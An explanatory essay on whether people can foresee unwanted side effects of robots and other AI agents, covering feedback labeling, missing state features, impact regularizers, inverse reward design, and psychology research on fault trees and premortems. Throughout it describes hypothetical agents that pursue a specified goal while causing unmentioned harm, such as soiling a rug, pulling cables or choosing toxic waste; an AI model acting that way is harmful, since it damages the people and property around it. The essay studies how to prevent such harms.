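# Whether People Can Anticipate Unwanted Side Effects They Have Never Observed

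## What an annotator is asked to foresee

A robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as it can. Its designers gave it a map and a reward for getting the box to the far wall, but they didn't mention the rug that lies on the straight line between start and goal. The robot takes the straight line, and the box leaves a streak of dirt on the rug. AI safety researchers call the dirt a *negative side effect*, which is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended effects. (An agent is any system, such as a robot or program, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.) The robot worked properly and may even have done its task perfectly, but the description it was given left out the rug.

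*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses this example to study a remedy in which people, called *annotators*, label situations as harmful or harmless, and the agent learns from the labels what to avoid. The annotator's job is easy after the robot has dirtied a rug, but preventing the first dirty rug requires the annotator to foresee a harm that the robot has not yet caused. The evidence on how well people can do that is scattered across psychology, engineering and research on learning agents.

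### From a label to a detour

The robot works from a *state*, a description of its situation at one moment, and each property in that description is a *feature*. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the state has four features: two coordinates for the robot's location, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. Pushing the box over one type of surface carries a penalty of 10, over another 5, and over the rest none. We will call these surfaces a pale rug, a doormat and bare floor. The robot starts without these penalty values.

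The robot picks a state and an action, such as pushing the box on a pale rug, and a person approves or disapproves. Approval counts as a penalty of zero and disapproval as a fixed penalty, which the researchers set at the highest in the problem, here 10. A random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learns from these labels and estimates penalties for states that nobody labelled. The result is the *penalty function*, which determines how strongly the robot should avoid a state or action. The robot then uses it to plan its route again.

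Labelling is practical because the labels extend to new states. The model uses only two of the four features, pushing and surface type. It doesn't use location, so a "no" about one corner of the pale rug can apply to the whole rug and to any other rug of the same type.

The robot still puts delivering the box first, and a *slack* δ limits how much extra time it may spend avoiding harm. If T* is the shortest possible time, the robot in effect considers all routes with T ≤ T* + δ and takes the one with the smallest total penalty. Suppose the only ten-move route has three moves over the pale rug, and the way round takes fourteen. The short route incurs a penalty of 30 and the long one incurs none. With a slack of four the robot goes round, but with a slack of zero it soils the rug despite what it has learned about it.

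Saisubramanian and colleagues tried removing surface type from the robot's state, since a robot built to push boxes may not need to know what the floor is made of. The robot then learned less well from feedback. The annotator disapproves of a push on the rug and approves of a push on the floorboards, but the robot can't tell these situations apart, so the labels contradict each other. It can only learn a general penalty for pushing, which is the same everywhere and gives it no reason to go around the rug. The annotator foresaw the harm correctly, but the robot could not learn to avoid it because its state left out surface type.

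*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) later used the same basic method. A robot learns a model of how severe side effects are, derives a penalty function from it and computes a new policy (its rule for choosing actions). Unlike in the earlier work, the robot selects the "critical states" in which to ask for feedback, and asks for detailed answers only in some of them, because nobody has time to label every state. The annotator answers only the questions the robot asks, so a harm that no question covers gets no label unless the model generalizes one from other labels.

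### Before the accident or after it

An annotator gives a *prospective label* before the agent has caused the harm in question, as when the owner looks at a floor plan and marks the rug as off limits. A *retrospective label* comes after someone has observed the harm, as when the owner comes home, finds the streak and marks the push that made it.

Most ways of collecting feedback can produce both prospective labels, given before a side effect happens, and labels given afterward. Approval of single actions suits prospective labels, since the robot can ask about a push before making it. Saisubramanian and colleagues also study corrections, where a person watches the robot work, stops it at an unacceptable action and names a better one. A correction is a prospective label only if the person steps in before the box reaches the rug. The same researchers also let the robot learn by trying actions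 and receiving penalties. In a real room that means soiling the rug, so they suggest using a simulator for risky settings. But the designer has to write the penalty into the simulator, and will leave it out if they don't foresee that the robot could soil the rug.

How much the difference matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If the rug is washable, it needs one cleaning, and a retrospective label protects it from then on. If the robot knocks over and breaks a vase, a retrospective label can protect only other vases. *Parenting* (2019), which describes a training method built on human input, gives a similar example in which the robot reaches its goal fastest by pushing a box down into a corner, where the box is stuck for good. For harms like these, only a prospective label is worth much, because the first accident does all the damage.

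*Parenting* deals with boxes getting stuck in corners by assuming that the human "parent" would never reinforce a highly undesirable action. That may well be true of actions the parent understands, but a box in a corner looks tidy, and the parent has to work out that the robot cannot get it out again before objecting. The box-pushing experiments make a similar assumption, because their labels come from an "oracle" that already has the right answers. This is a good way to compare feedback formats, but it provides no evidence about what people foresee.

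### Recognition, prediction and generation

"Foreseeing a side effect" covers at least three different jobs, and the robot's room has an example of each.

*Recognition* is judging a described outcome. The annotator reads "the box has left a streak of dirt on the rug" and says whether that is bad. *Prediction* is saying what outcome an action will have. The annotator sees the box one move away from the rug and says what the next move will do. *Generation* is thinking of possible harms without a prompt. The annotator gets the task and a plan of the room, and has to work out that the rug, the vase and the corner could each be a problem.

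To disapprove a push because of the dirt, an annotator has to predict the dirt and also mind it. The annotator doesn't have to think of the possibility unprompted, because the query already contains the words "pale rug". Someone did that earlier, when they decided that the state should include surface type. Even with this prompt, Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to approve or disapprove actions in isolation, because a single action doesn't show what the robot is doing overall.

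Research on drivers gives some reason to doubt that success at one of these jobs indicates success at the others. In *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026) randomly split 225 drivers between two tests built on film of real traffic. In one, 119 drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard, a task closer to recognition than the other test. In the other, 106 drivers watched clips that cut to black just as the hazard began to develop, then picked what would happen next from four options. Experienced drivers beat novices on both tests, but drivers who had been in a collision did worse than the rest only on the button test, where they responded more slowly. The collisions were self-reported and the groups were of unequal size, so the collision result is weak evidence by itself.

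The same researchers describe an earlier comparison in which Chinese, Spanish and British drivers saw identical hazards in both kinds of test. The British drivers were faster and more accurate on the button test, but the national differences disappeared on the prediction test. The likely explanation is that drivers who are used to rough traffic can see what is about to happen but don't count it as a hazard. An annotator can likewise predict the dirt on the rug and still approve, because they don't count it as a problem.

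The form of the question may matter too. *The hazard prediction test* (Ventsislavova and Crundall, 2018) had some drivers type what would happen next and others choose from four options. In a matched comparison of 20 drivers per format, those who chose from options did somewhat better, but with p = .07 and so few people, the difference could be noise. Timing had a much larger effect. Drivers who typed their answers were right 72% of the time when the clip ended as the hazard was starting, 51% when it ended about 0.6 seconds sooner, and 29% when it ended about 1.2 seconds sooner. Road hazards differ from household ones, so these percentages should not be applied to the robot's room. But they show how quickly prediction gets worse without visible cues, and an annotator who has only a floor plan has no such cues. Even the drivers who typed were looking at a particular road at a particular moment,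 and did not have to list everything that might go wrong on a drive they had not yet taken.

### Never observed by whom

The phrase "side effects they have never observed" has an ambiguity in it that changes how hard the question is.

"Never observed" can mean *never observed by this annotator*. Someone who has always lived with tiled floors may not know what dragging a box does to wool, though any furniture mover could tell them. It can also mean *never caused by this agent*. A new robot has not soiled anything yet, but the annotator and the mover have both seen dirty rugs. Or it can mean *never seen by anyone*. For example, the rubber on a new design of wheel might react with the dye in the rug.

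Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, treats surprise as relative to somebody's knowledge and distinguishes three kinds of surprising extreme events. Some are unknown to everybody. Others are unknown to the people doing the assessment but known to someone else. The third kind are events that people know about but judge so improbable that they don't believe they will occur. This third kind doesn't correspond to any one of the three senses above. An annotator who has seen a box soil a rug may consider it too unlikely here to label, and so leave the same gap in the labels as one who never thought of it.

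To prevent an agent's first accident, people only need to foresee harms that *this agent* has never caused, which requires much less than foreseeing what nobody has ever seen. A lot of what looks like failure of imagination may be failure to ask the right person. Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, argues that many and perhaps most of the surprises that derail projects were knowable in advance, though "most" is his impression and not a count. He notes that investigations after disasters commonly find that someone on the project knew the crucial fact but it never reached the people in charge. He also allows for surprises that come from unforeseen interactions among familiar parts, which are closer to the wheel and the dye. Annotators could therefore foresee the dirty rug in one study and miss the wheel and the dye in another without the two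 results contradicting each other.

### The claim to test

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey of the field by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), contains the most direct statement that foresight will fall short. It says that in practice "it is not feasible to anticipate all possible negative side effects" and encode them accurately in the agent's model at design time. Their other work varies in how strongly it words this claim. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) says that side effects "may not be easy to identify" at that stage, while *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) calls identifying all of them "practically impossible".

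The survey gives three reasons why an agent may lack this knowledge. The first is that side effects are inherently hard to identify in advance, which nearly restates the claim. The second is *distributional shift*, where people use a system in settings that differ from those in which its makers trained and tested it, and designers find it hard to assess the difference beforehand. For example, the robot learned in a room with bare floors but now works in a room with a rug. The third is that many side effects violate a user's preferences, which vary between individuals and cultures and are hard for designers to write down. This obstacle differs from the other two because an annotator can predict the streak of dirt exactly and still not know whether the rug's owner would care.

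Taken literally, the claim that people do not anticipate all side effects is very easy to establish, since a single missed harm in a single home is enough. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that developers could anticipate or detect some side effects before deployment, but set those aside to concentrate on the ones that appear afterwards. That is a sensible choice of subject, but it limits the evidence to harms that were not prevented before deployment, such as their real-world examples from robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars. We cannot learn from these cases, however many we collect, how many other harms designers foresaw and prevented.

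So the useful version of the claim states how much people foresee and how much of what they foresee is real. Engineers have a measure for each in hazard analysis, the systematic search for hazards (conditions or events that could lead to harm) before they cause an accident. *Completeness* is the share of the real hazards that an analysis finds. *Discrimination* is the share of the hazards it lists that turn out to be real. If the robot's room contains five real hazards, and an annotator lists eight things, four of which are among the five, completeness is 80% and discrimination is 50%. Both matter for labels. An annotator who disapproves every push on every surface has perfect completeness, but the penalty is then the same everywhere, so the robot still takes the direct route across the rug.

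Discrimination is easier to measure than completeness, because there is a list to check. Completeness is a share of all the real hazards, including those that nobody has found. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) used both measures on a chemical plant and noted that calculating completeness directly "to some extent begs the question". Their alternatives included comparing an analysis with accident histories from similar plants, and waiting to see what went wrong once the plant was running.

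## What labels given in advance can miss in a new environment

Labels collected in one home can fail in another even if the annotator makes no mistakes. This limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies no matter how good people turn out to be at imagining harms.

### A feature that nobody recorded

Suppose the box-pushing robot learns from labels in one house, and its owner then moves to another. Both houses have loose cables hidden under their vinyl floors, beneath 2% of the floor in the old house and 30% in the new one. A box pushed over a cable snags it and pulls it out of its socket, which carries a penalty of 10, the same as soiling the pale rug.

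Let x stand for the features that the annotator sees and the robot records (pushing, vinyl floor), z for the features missing from the record (cable or no cable), and h(x, z) for the harm. Spots with and without a cable have the same x, so they have to share a label. The best label, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is the average harm over z in the place where the annotator gave it:

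label(x) = Σ h(x, z) · P(z | x), summed over the values of z

In the old house this is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and an annotator who calls the floor "safe" is nearly right. In the new house the true figure is 0.30 × 10 = 3.0, but the robot sees the same vinyl and keeps the old label. Collecting more labels in the old house won't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

The outdated label can even make the robot choose the worse route. Suppose the direct route has three moves over a doormat, with an expected damage of 5 each, and seven over vinyl, while the detour has fourteen moves over vinyl. There are no cables under the doormat. In the old house, the expected damage is 16.4 on the direct route and 2.8 on the detour, so the robot is right to take the detour. In the new house, it is 36 on the direct route and 42 on the detour. The robot still takes the detour, and so does more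 damage than a robot with no labels, which would take the shortest route.

An annotator who knows that cables snag can't help, just as when the robot's state left out surface type. But a missing feature doesn't always cause this problem. If the new house also had cables under 2% of its floor, a label of 0.2 would still be right on average, though wrong for each spot.

The snags look random to the robot because the same push over the same vinyl sometimes does harm but usually doesn't. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues compare ten methods for avoiding side effects and class eight as dealing with deterministic ones, which always occur when the conditions for them arise.

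### Combinations, delay and wear

Even a complete list of features isn't enough when a harm depends on several of them together. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a user who doesn't mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. Suppose the user has a cat. An annotator who considers one door at a time may approve an open kitchen door, because the front door is shut, and an open front door, because the cat is in the kitchen. Each open door then gets a penalty of zero, so the total penalty for opening both is also zero, even though the cat can then get out. A random forest can learn that the combination is bad if someone has labelled a state with both doors open.

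With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. At ten seconds each, an annotator could check the pairs in about half an hour and the triples in a little over three hours, which is tedious but possible. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and the triples would take about 450 hours. These counts are too low, because two features with two values each can combine in four ways. Checking every combination is therefore impractical when there are many features, but people may still notice the dangerous ones, because they don't usually look for dangers by working through a list. Someone who thinks about where the cat wants to go will think of the two doors quite quickly.

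Labels given in advance can also miss delayed side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that leaves the front door open when it goes shopping, so that the wind later knocks over a vase. An annotator who sees the open door while the vase is still upright has to predict the wind, because nothing in that state is harmful in itself. Some delays are much longer. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention decision-support and recommender systems, whose effects on health, cognitive ability or the climate may not be immediate.

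Harm can also build up. Suppose each push wears away a thousandth of the varnish on a wooden floor. An annotator who approves one push is right that it does no visible damage, but after a thousand pushes the wood is bare. If the state doesn't record how often the robot has crossed the floor, push 1 and push 1,000 happen in the same state and must get the same penalty. If a ruined floor deserves a total penalty of 10, each push should get 0.01. But the annotator can only choose 0 or 10 for each push, which would add up to 0 or 10,000. A feature that counts crossings would solve this, though someone would have to think of wear to add it.

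### What harmless experience proves

The owner could let the robot work for a while and see whether anything goes wrong, instead of trying to imagine harms. Suppose it makes 300 pushes without harm. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives how high the rate of harm could still be after such a run. If each push does harm with probability θ, the chance that n pushes in a row are harmless is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the run at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for small θ. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 300 pushes, the limit is about 1%, so a robot that makes fifty pushes a day could work for six days without harm and still have a rate of harm that would produce an accident every two days on average.

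The derivation assumes independent trials from a single distribution, and both conditions are easy to break. If the robot goes over the same ten squares thirty times, it has made 300 pushes but tested only ten squares for cables. For ten trials, the exact calculation gives a limit of 26%. The 1% limit also applies only to the house where the robot made the pushes. If the old house has no cables, the robot can make 300 harmless pushes there, then move to the house with cables under 30% of the floor, where its chance of pushing across ten random squares without causing harm is about 3%.

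After some kinds of harm have occurred, one can ask how likely the others are. Painsky's example is a report on cancer in New Zealand, which distinguished 75 types. Among Māori women and girls under 30, there were 58 new cases in one year, of 37 different types. The absence of the other 38 types doesn't show that they are impossible. With the usual correction for 75 types, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.6% on each missing type's share of cases. This correction requires knowing the number of types, which nobody knows for a robot's side effects. Painsky's method doesn't need that number, and it gives a limit of about 9% for the same 58 cases.

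The *Good–Turing estimate*, which came out of wartime work on the Enigma cipher, answers a related question: how likely is it that the next event will be of a kind not seen before? The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Imagine a repair service that has recorded 40 mishaps with household robots. There were 22 dirty rugs, 9 scratched walls, 5 toppled plants, and 4 mishaps that were each the only one of their kind. The estimate is 4/40, so there is about a 10% chance that the next mishap will be something new. To see why this is reasonable, take each mishap out of the record in turn and check whether the remaining 39 include another like it. For 36 of them they do, and for 4 they don't. (Capture-recapture estimates of missed hazards work from a similar idea, using the overlap between separate lists.)

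The Good–Turing estimate is on average very close to the true probability, according to a result that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates. Proportional accuracy is harder to achieve, and it matters when the unseen harms are rare and serious, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 is very different from one of 1 in 100,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can achieve it for every distribution. The Good–Turing estimate also doesn't indicate what the new mishap will be or how bad, and like the rule of three, it holds only for the environment where the records were collected. For example, a repair service's records from a city of tiled flats would give a misleading figure for a town of carpeted houses.

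### The lava that the designer forgot

A robot might instead allow for its designer having left something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot will travel among lawns and dirt paths. She writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the robot does, which favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never thought of. Her rule scores lava arbitrarily, so the robot may drive into it.

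They treat the rule as evidence of what Alice wants, given the terrain she had in mind. The robot considers many candidates for her true reward function and works out how likely she would have been to write her rule if each were correct. The likelihood is proportional to exp(β × R), where R is the reward that the candidate would give a robot following her rule in the training environment, and β stands for how good a designer she is. The training environment has no lava, so R is the same whether the candidate scores lava at −10, 0 or +10, and Alice's rule gives the robot no reason to prefer one of these to another. The robot then plans for the worst case among the candidates, so it counts lava as −10 and goes round it.

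Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. In the simple version, the robot had a lava sensor and inferred that the score attached to it was unreliable. In the harder version, the robot had only 50 raw readings for each square and a reward rule fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, but it avoided the lava about as well as in the simple version. It did considerably worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to give lava one of those three labels.

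So inverse reward design can deal with a feature that nobody named, as long as the robot's readings show that something is unfamiliar. It would not help with the cables, because vinyl with a cable under it gives the same readings as any other vinyl, and the robot would rely on its label for vinyl. The designer in these experiments was also simulated, like the oracle in the box-pushing ones, so the experiments can't show which omissions people make.

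Planning for the worst also has a drawback, because the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expected the next step to be having the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) soon took up this idea.

### Asking what may change

Zhang and colleagues designed their method around asking the user questions. Their robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can, in a building with carpets, boxes and doors. The robot may change some features, such as its own position, while others, such as a priceless vase, are locked. The rest are unknown because the user hasn't said whether the robot may change them, and it treats these as locked until it gets permission. The quickest path crosses a carpet, which the robot would make dirty, so it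 won't go that way without asking.

To ask fewer questions, the robot works out its best plan for each set of answers the user might give, and doesn't ask about features that none of these plans would change. In the example, this rules out one box and one door, and leaves a carpet, a door and two boxes. If the user will only answer about k features, the robot chooses the k with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by not asking about a different k features. Shortcuts in this calculation may make the questions less useful, but they can't make the robot less safe, because it still changes nothing without permission.

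"Unknown" here means only that the robot doesn't know whether the user minds a side effect. It already knows that the carpet exists and that driving over it leaves dirt. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot has a complete model of its surroundings, so, as with the box-pushing queries, someone else has already identified the possible side effects. A cable missing from the model is neither locked nor unknown, so the robot can't ask about it and may pull it out even while leaving every listed feature alone.

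In a follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the robot ask about as few potential side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the robot stops work if it proves there is no safe plan.

More recent methods try to identify features that people have taught badly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. If the distance to a laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot. Their new demonstrations improved what the robot learned when it named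 the feature, but made it slightly worse when they got no guidance or only watched the robot perform. Much of the advantage came from the extra weight the robot could give to a feature it had named, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers applied the same weighting throughout.

The participants who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had told everyone the task's four aims in advance. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements that differ in the feature in doubt. In simulation, this raised the reward by 13% on average after five questions, compared with a standard way of choosing the questions.

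Both methods start from a given list of candidate features. A language model then removes those that don't matter for the task, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* instructs the model to drop any feature whose relevance is unclear. This saves the user from pointless questions about apples and forks. But Zhang and colleagues do the opposite with doubtful features, and if a harm is rare or surprising, the relevance of the feature involved is likely to look unclear, so the model may drop it.

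Other methods can extend the list. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person teaches the robot a new feature by guiding it from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to well away from it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that uses spoken corrections instead. When someone watching the robot says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model writes code for a new feature, the distance to the laptop. It may then widen the feature to all electronics, so that the same correction also covers a phone the robot has never been near.

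This is real progress on the missing-feature problem, because the list no longer has to be complete before the robot starts work. But the person still has to notice that the robot is doing something wrong. They can do that when a cup of coffee is moving towards a laptop, but if a cable is hidden under the vinyl, they won't notice anything wrong until the robot snags it.

### Caution about any change

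A robot could avoid much of this problem without a list of harms by trying to change as little as possible. People have already arranged most homes and workplaces to suit themselves, so leaving things as they are is a sensible default. It would protect the vase, the rug and many things nobody thought to mention.

Lindner and colleagues review methods of this kind, called *impact regularizers*. The robot maximizes R − λ·d, where R is its task reward, d is the distance between the actual state and a baseline state, and λ is the weight on that distance. The baseline is usually the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing.

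However, d measures the size of a change, not whether anyone minds it. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose AI controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Suppose one reaction releases 100 kg of oxygen and another, equally productive, releases 60 kg of toxic waste. The controller prefers the toxic reaction for every λ above zero. Raising λ far enough makes it shut the plant down, but never makes it switch to the oxygen reaction. It would also have no incentive to capture carbon dioxide, even if doing so were free, because that is also a change. Designers can tell the controller which changes are good or bad, but then they again have to foresee particular effects.

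Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. An AI system driving a car on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing. And in surroundings where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost anything the robot does counts as a big change, so it may not act at all until the designer lowers λ. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ in steps can turn a useless robot directly into an unsafe one.

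Accounting for delayed effects takes extra work, because the robot has to simulate what happens after each action. Some methods assume that the robot will do nothing further after acting, so a robot that jumps gets a penalty for a landing it had no chance to plan.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a large d could prompt the robot to ask its designer for feedback, instead of just adding a penalty. This would replace an open-ended search for harms with a much easier judgement about one particular change. But the robot can only compute d from the features in its state, and Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that such methods assume those features are sufficient. A robot that records only rugs, boxes and doors can pull a cable out of its socket and measure no change. General caution removes the need to foresee the snag, but someone still has to give the robot a way to detect cables.

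## Experiments on how well people imagine failures

Psychologists have studied how well people foresee failures since the 1970s, though with cars, wars and project plans instead of robots.

### The car that won't start

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a *fault tree*, a diagram whose branches show the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a line for "all other problems". College students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimate how many of the delays came from each cause. Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three branches missing. All the students were told that the branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

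*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which students used a tree of possible car problems to estimate what share of delays each problem caused. Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other" problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have put about 46.8% under "other", the sum of those two figures, but they put only 14%. They assigned most of the missing delays to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The paper also reports results for 29 professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

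| Group | Missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other" if all missing delays had moved there | Share of missing delays that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing delays to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. The difference may not mean much with so few mechanics, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased. They still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

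A second study by the 1978 team repeated the result and also found that people who saw a tree with branches removed thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An annotator who gets a short list of hazards may likewise conclude that the robot is fairly safe.

### Why the missing branches got so little

The students in this experiment didn't have to name causes, so the result doesn't directly show that they failed to think of the ignition. Slovic and colleagues explain the result by *availability*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider two other explanations. The categories may be ambiguous, so that one person counts a fault under "battery" and another under "other". Or the students may have reasonably trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes.

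People may also begin by giving every category on the page an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies that support this. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

This fits one row of the table well. An equal share is a seventh with the full tree and a quarter with the pruned one, which is 1.75 times as much. The first group of students gave "other" 1.8 times as much as students with the full tree, so the number of lines on the page could account for the whole increase. The factors for the second group and the mechanics were 2.9 and 3.6, so they seem to have allowed to some extent for what was missing.

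The effect of categories on probability judgements has held up moderately well. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman repeated a related set of experiments from 2003 with 603 Americans online. They found the effect again in several scenarios, though weaker than before, but no consistent support for it in two others.

Whichever explanation is right, people take a hazard more seriously when it is named. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people judge a possibility more likely when its description spells out what it includes. An annotator should therefore judge "damage to the floor" less likely than "scratches, dirt, water stains or pulled cables", although the first description covers everything in the second.

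When people have no list to prompt them, what they think of depends partly on what they have heard about. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest people, but they thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, when diabetes killed about twice as many. In alternate months of one year, one newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes, and another reported 208 and one. The estimates followed newspaper coverage closely even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates, although the public's interests may also shape what newspapers print. If annotators are similar, they will think of the robot falling downstairs sooner than they think of it slowly wearing away the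 varnish.

Experience can also limit what people prepare for. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 flood plain study in which Robert Kates observed that managers seemed to regard losses from recent floods as the largest worth worrying about.

### Explaining a failure as if it had happened

People might foresee more if they had to explain a failure instead of estimating its chances. In *prospective hindsight*, they imagine that an event has already happened and give reasons for it. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends this in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007). He cites 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and writes that prospective hindsight increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

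But Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess whether people's reasons were correct or how good they were. Collins, in *The premortem*, compares Klein's sentence with the original finding that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might occur.

This difference matters a lot for labels. Suppose an annotator lists ten ways the box-pushing robot could do damage, and four are real hazards. With 30% more ideas, the list grows to thirteen. If the three new ideas are as good as the old ones, the annotator has found about one more real hazard. If all three are far-fetched, completeness doesn't change and discrimination falls from 40% to 31%.

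### Premortems

Klein turned prospective hindsight into a meeting called a *premortem*. The leader explains the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then read the reasons out one at a time, starting with the project manager. The project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

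Part of the benefit of a premortem may come from getting people to share what they already know, rather than from helping them imagine new failures. Collins retells Klein's example of a military software project in which a previously silent team member said during the premortem that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

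Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the premortem on 178 university students, split across five conditions, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins's summary, a premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group once the students had thought of solutions. Lower confidence is an improvement if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show that the students found the plan's real weaknesses.

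Newer experiments mostly have the same limitation. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) showed 53 students a plan that gave everyone at a university five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the premortem led to better ideas, but the results they report are ratings of confidence and understanding.

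The method may also steer people towards causes outside their control. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that it reduced overconfidence but led people to blame their imagined failures more on things like the weather or bad luck than on their own skill or effort. A robot's designer who did the same might list careless owners as a cause of failure but overlook the robot's lack of a surface sensor.

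Studies of real projects at least show what a premortem produces. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, 68 people in all, early in year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure. Excessive complexity was a main theme, but few teams made their games simpler. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and credited the method with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. These results don't show how many of the listed risks were real.

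Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran the most informative experiment, which Collins describes in detail. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a real project, so a panel of senior academics could check which of the teams' risks matched the surprises that had occurred in it. The panel also scored every risk for creativity and plausibility.

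Premortem teams found more of the real surprises than brainstorming teams did, and more risks that scored highly on both scales. The study measured the failures that teams found, and its participants knew the field. But it shows only that premortems did better than brainstorming on one project, and they could do so while still missing most of what goes wrong.

### Judging foresight after the event

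*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, gives reasons to doubt the common claim after an accident that anyone could have seen it coming. In the first of three experiments, about 370 students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as what had really happened. All of them then estimated the probability of each outcome.

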